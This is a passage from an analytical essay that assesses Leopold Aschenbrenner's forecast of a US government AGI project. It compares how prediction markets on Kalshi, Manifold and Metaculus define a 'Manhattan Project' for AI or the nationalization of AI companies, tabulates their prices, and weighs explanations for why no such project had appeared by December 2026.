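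In the profile, *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.*, Aschenbrenner said that 2027 would be "the last year that anything in modern life still feels a little normal". This suggests he has not given up his timetable for AI, but the remark is not about what the US government will do.

### What the prediction markets were asking

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, so a price of 40 cents on the dollar implies roughly a 40% chance. Kalshi uses real money, while Manifold uses play money called mana. Metaculus collects forecasts without trading. Every question has resolution criteria, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes as "the small print explaining what counts".

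Resolution criteria for questions about a new Manhattan Project vary widely. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* follows Aschenbrenner closely. It resolves to yes only if at least 200 researchers move to a secure location, the project is mainly about national security, and it spends a trillion dollars on compute before the market closes. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, which takes its wording from a 2024 forecasting quiz by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, is much looser. It counts any single government AI project of $10 billion or more, whether or not it is secret or aims at AGI, but not small grants to many laboratories.

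The Genesis Mission shows how much the choice of rule matters. A notice on a forum for investment professionals, *The U.S. Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, called it "a Manhattan Project-like AI science push". It falls far short of the strict rule, since it has not moved any AGI team to a secure site and its budget is a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars. But it might nearly qualify under the loose rule. Federal and company pledges already total about $7.5 billion, so another round could take it past $10 billion. Traders would then have to argue about whether Genesis is a single project, because it has one director and one platform, or a collection of grants, because the research money goes to almost 300 teams.

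The market on the China commission's proposal, Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, was clearer. Its creator wanted to see Congress approve $50 billion to $100 billion by June 30, 2025. When Stargate appeared, traders briefly wondered whether it would count, but the creator said a private venture would not be enough. The deadline passed without any such law.

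Nationalization is just as difficult to define. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* defines "hard" nationalization as majority ownership or comprehensive control. "Soft" nationalization requires control over two of management, operations and finance, and a single measure is enough to establish each kind of control. Senator Sanders's bill would give the public board seats and half the shares. That would count as soft nationalization but not, by itself, as hard, because half is not a majority. Altman's 5% would not meet the ownership threshold of 25% of the votes. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic arguably met the operational condition for a few weeks, because government approval of foreign customers is one of the listed measures.

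Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* excludes government contracts but counts a forced shutdown of the company, even if no official ever runs it. A shutdown forced by a regulator could therefore resolve the question to yes without meeting any of the six tests. On Manifold's matching question, *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, the creator leaned toward counting an order that forced the company into a federal project.

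Kalshi's question turns on whether the government has taken "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) asks about roughly the same thing before 2029. Two broader questions are CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, which reports a Manifold market, and Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*

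| Question | Price or forecast | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| AGI "Manhattan Project" before 2029, strict rule | 40%, later 35% | 9,002 mana |
| Public AI "Manhattan Project" in the US or China, loose rule | By 2026: 34%, later 8%. By 2028: 54%, later 59% | 221 mana |
| Congress funds the commission's program by June 30, 2025 | 8%, then 4%, then 5% | 6,101 mana |
| Any frontier company nationalized by January 1, 2030 | Soft 78%, hard 47% | 8,274 mana |
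| US control of OpenAI before 2030 | 21% | About 21,000 mana |
| Operational control of any AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi) | 37% in March 2026, then 34% to 43% in April | 419 contracts |
| Control of any AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | 82 forecasters |
| A top US AI lab nationalized by 2030 | 42%, later 65% in June 2026 | 39 forecasters |
| Launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI | Median of May 2028 in December 2024, and November 2027 in October 2025 | 71 forecasters, later 89 |

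These numbers deserve little weight individually. The Kalshi price fell nine points on April 16, 2026, and rose nine points two days later. Octagon AI found no cause for either move. Each contract pays at most a dollar, so the 419 contracts can pay out no more than $419 in total.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Play-money traders gave a higher probability to the government spending a trillion dollars on a secure AGI project than Metaculus forecasters gave to it taking control of at least one AI company or project, yet it is difficult to imagine the first happening without the second. Perhaps some traders were betting on the question's title and not its rules, though one did object that a trillion dollars was a very high bar. Another pointed out that such projects tend to be secret, so the market might resolve to no while one was under way, as it would have for the Manhattan Project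 in 1943.

Traders also reacted strongly to public statements. In June 2026, after Trump discussed public shares in AI companies, traders' odds of a federal stake in OpenAI rose from 14% to 64% within days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. The site warned then that statements were driving most of the rise, and the government had not taken a stake by early December. The 65% figure for nationalizing a top laboratory also dates from June, when Anthropic's models were offline.

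Metaculus forecasters expected a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project toward AGI to launch by about the end of 2027, but in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) they gave about a 10% chance that the first AGI would come from a government project. Both forecasts could be right if the government starts late or a company builds AGI first.

The most useful forecast came from a workshop, because it gave a separate probability for each form a project might take. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, asked participants whether a government-led project would be the first to build and acquire a very advanced AI system. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. A government laboratory and a nationalized company got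 4% each, and legal compulsion of a private company got 3%. These add up to 34%, of which only 7 points involve nationalization or compulsion. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing fits this forecast better than the phrase "Manhattan Project" does.

### Explanations for the gap

Cheng and Katzke gave one explanation in advance. They thought a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic because AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. Events have supported their point about money. Even the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus came from Nvidia, not the government. Private wealth also gave the government less leverage as a customer. One commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) had expected federal contracts to become a big part of the leading companies' revenue,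 which would have looked like soft nationalization. But the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost was tiny relative to the company's size.

Plentiful private capital explains why the money test failed and may explain why consolidation didn't happen, but it doesn't explain why the federal government didn't take command. The government can still give orders to a rich company and require its researchers to hold security clearances.

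Dubach puts more weight on politics, describing a turn toward commerce and deregulation under Trump that Aschenbrenner had not assumed. The chip sales to China are good evidence for this, because a government that thought of AGI as the next atomic bomb would be unlikely to sell a rival the means to build it for a share of the revenue. The June 2026 export controls are evidence against it as a complete explanation, since the same administration took two American models off the market. Even then, officials left the training of new models to the companies.

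If the administration's preferences were decisive, the forecast was wrong in an important way, because Aschenbrenner did not make The Project conditional on who was president. He wrote in Situational Awareness that the country would need the government "regardless of the Administration". China offers a rough check on whether such preferences are decisive. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* contrasts an American plan that relies on private enterprise with a Chinese plan, published three days later, that emphasizes state-led development. Yet no public evidence shows a Chinese state project to build AGI either, so a preference for state leadership does not seem to be enough to produce one.

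Zvi Mowshowitz warned in 2024 that officials might notice too late, as they did with Covid. That would explain 2025 quite well, but it fits 2026 less well, because by then officials were alarmed enough to restrict new models. Situational Awareness had predicted that the mood in Washington would change "around 26/27", so the alarm came roughly on schedule, but it led to lists of approved customers, a voluntary accord and a debate in Congress about slowing AI down. Most of the frightened people in 2026 were asking how to make the companies more careful rather than whether to start an AGI Manhattan Project. Six months is not long, but it is much longer than Washington took to respond to Covid, which Aschenbrenner himself had used as a precedent.

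A trader on the Manifold question about OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, arguing that the government never took official control of the social media companies, despite their strategic value, because "They don't need to". Cheng and Katzke had made a similar argument about AI. Anthropic, for instance, signed a partnership with the Energy Department, promised $50 billion for American data centers and let officials evaluate its models before release, according to Prediction Hunt's *US Equity Stake in Anthropic Drops to 16% Before 2027* (2026). OpenAI held back a new model when the administration asked.

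The problem with this explanation is that Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government still did not take it over. Officials turned to OpenAI instead. The government seems to need only one company to cooperate. If so, competition gives it some of the power that Aschenbrenner thought it would get from a merger, while a merger would leave officials with no other company to turn to. Competition looks like the strongest single explanation for what happened in 2026, though it would be a weaker one if one company got far ahead or if all of them refused the same request.

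The last possibility is that it is too early to judge the forecast. The mid-2026 scorecard in effect takes this position by leaving The Project open, and this explanation is the hardest to test before 2028. Still, the Manhattan Project took shape well before its formal approval, so an AGI project due by 2028 might already have left some traces. In December 2026 there was no known request to Congress for an AGI program, no known site, and no known official with authority over the companies' research, although some of this could be secret.

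Construction times are another problem for Aschenbrenner's schedule. Most of OpenAI's Ohio campus, for example, will not be ready by 2028. A federal project that began in 2027 could not build a trillion-dollar cluster from nothing by his deadline, so it would have to use the companies' existing data centers. It would therefore have to start by combining the leading companies' work, which now looks like the least likely step.
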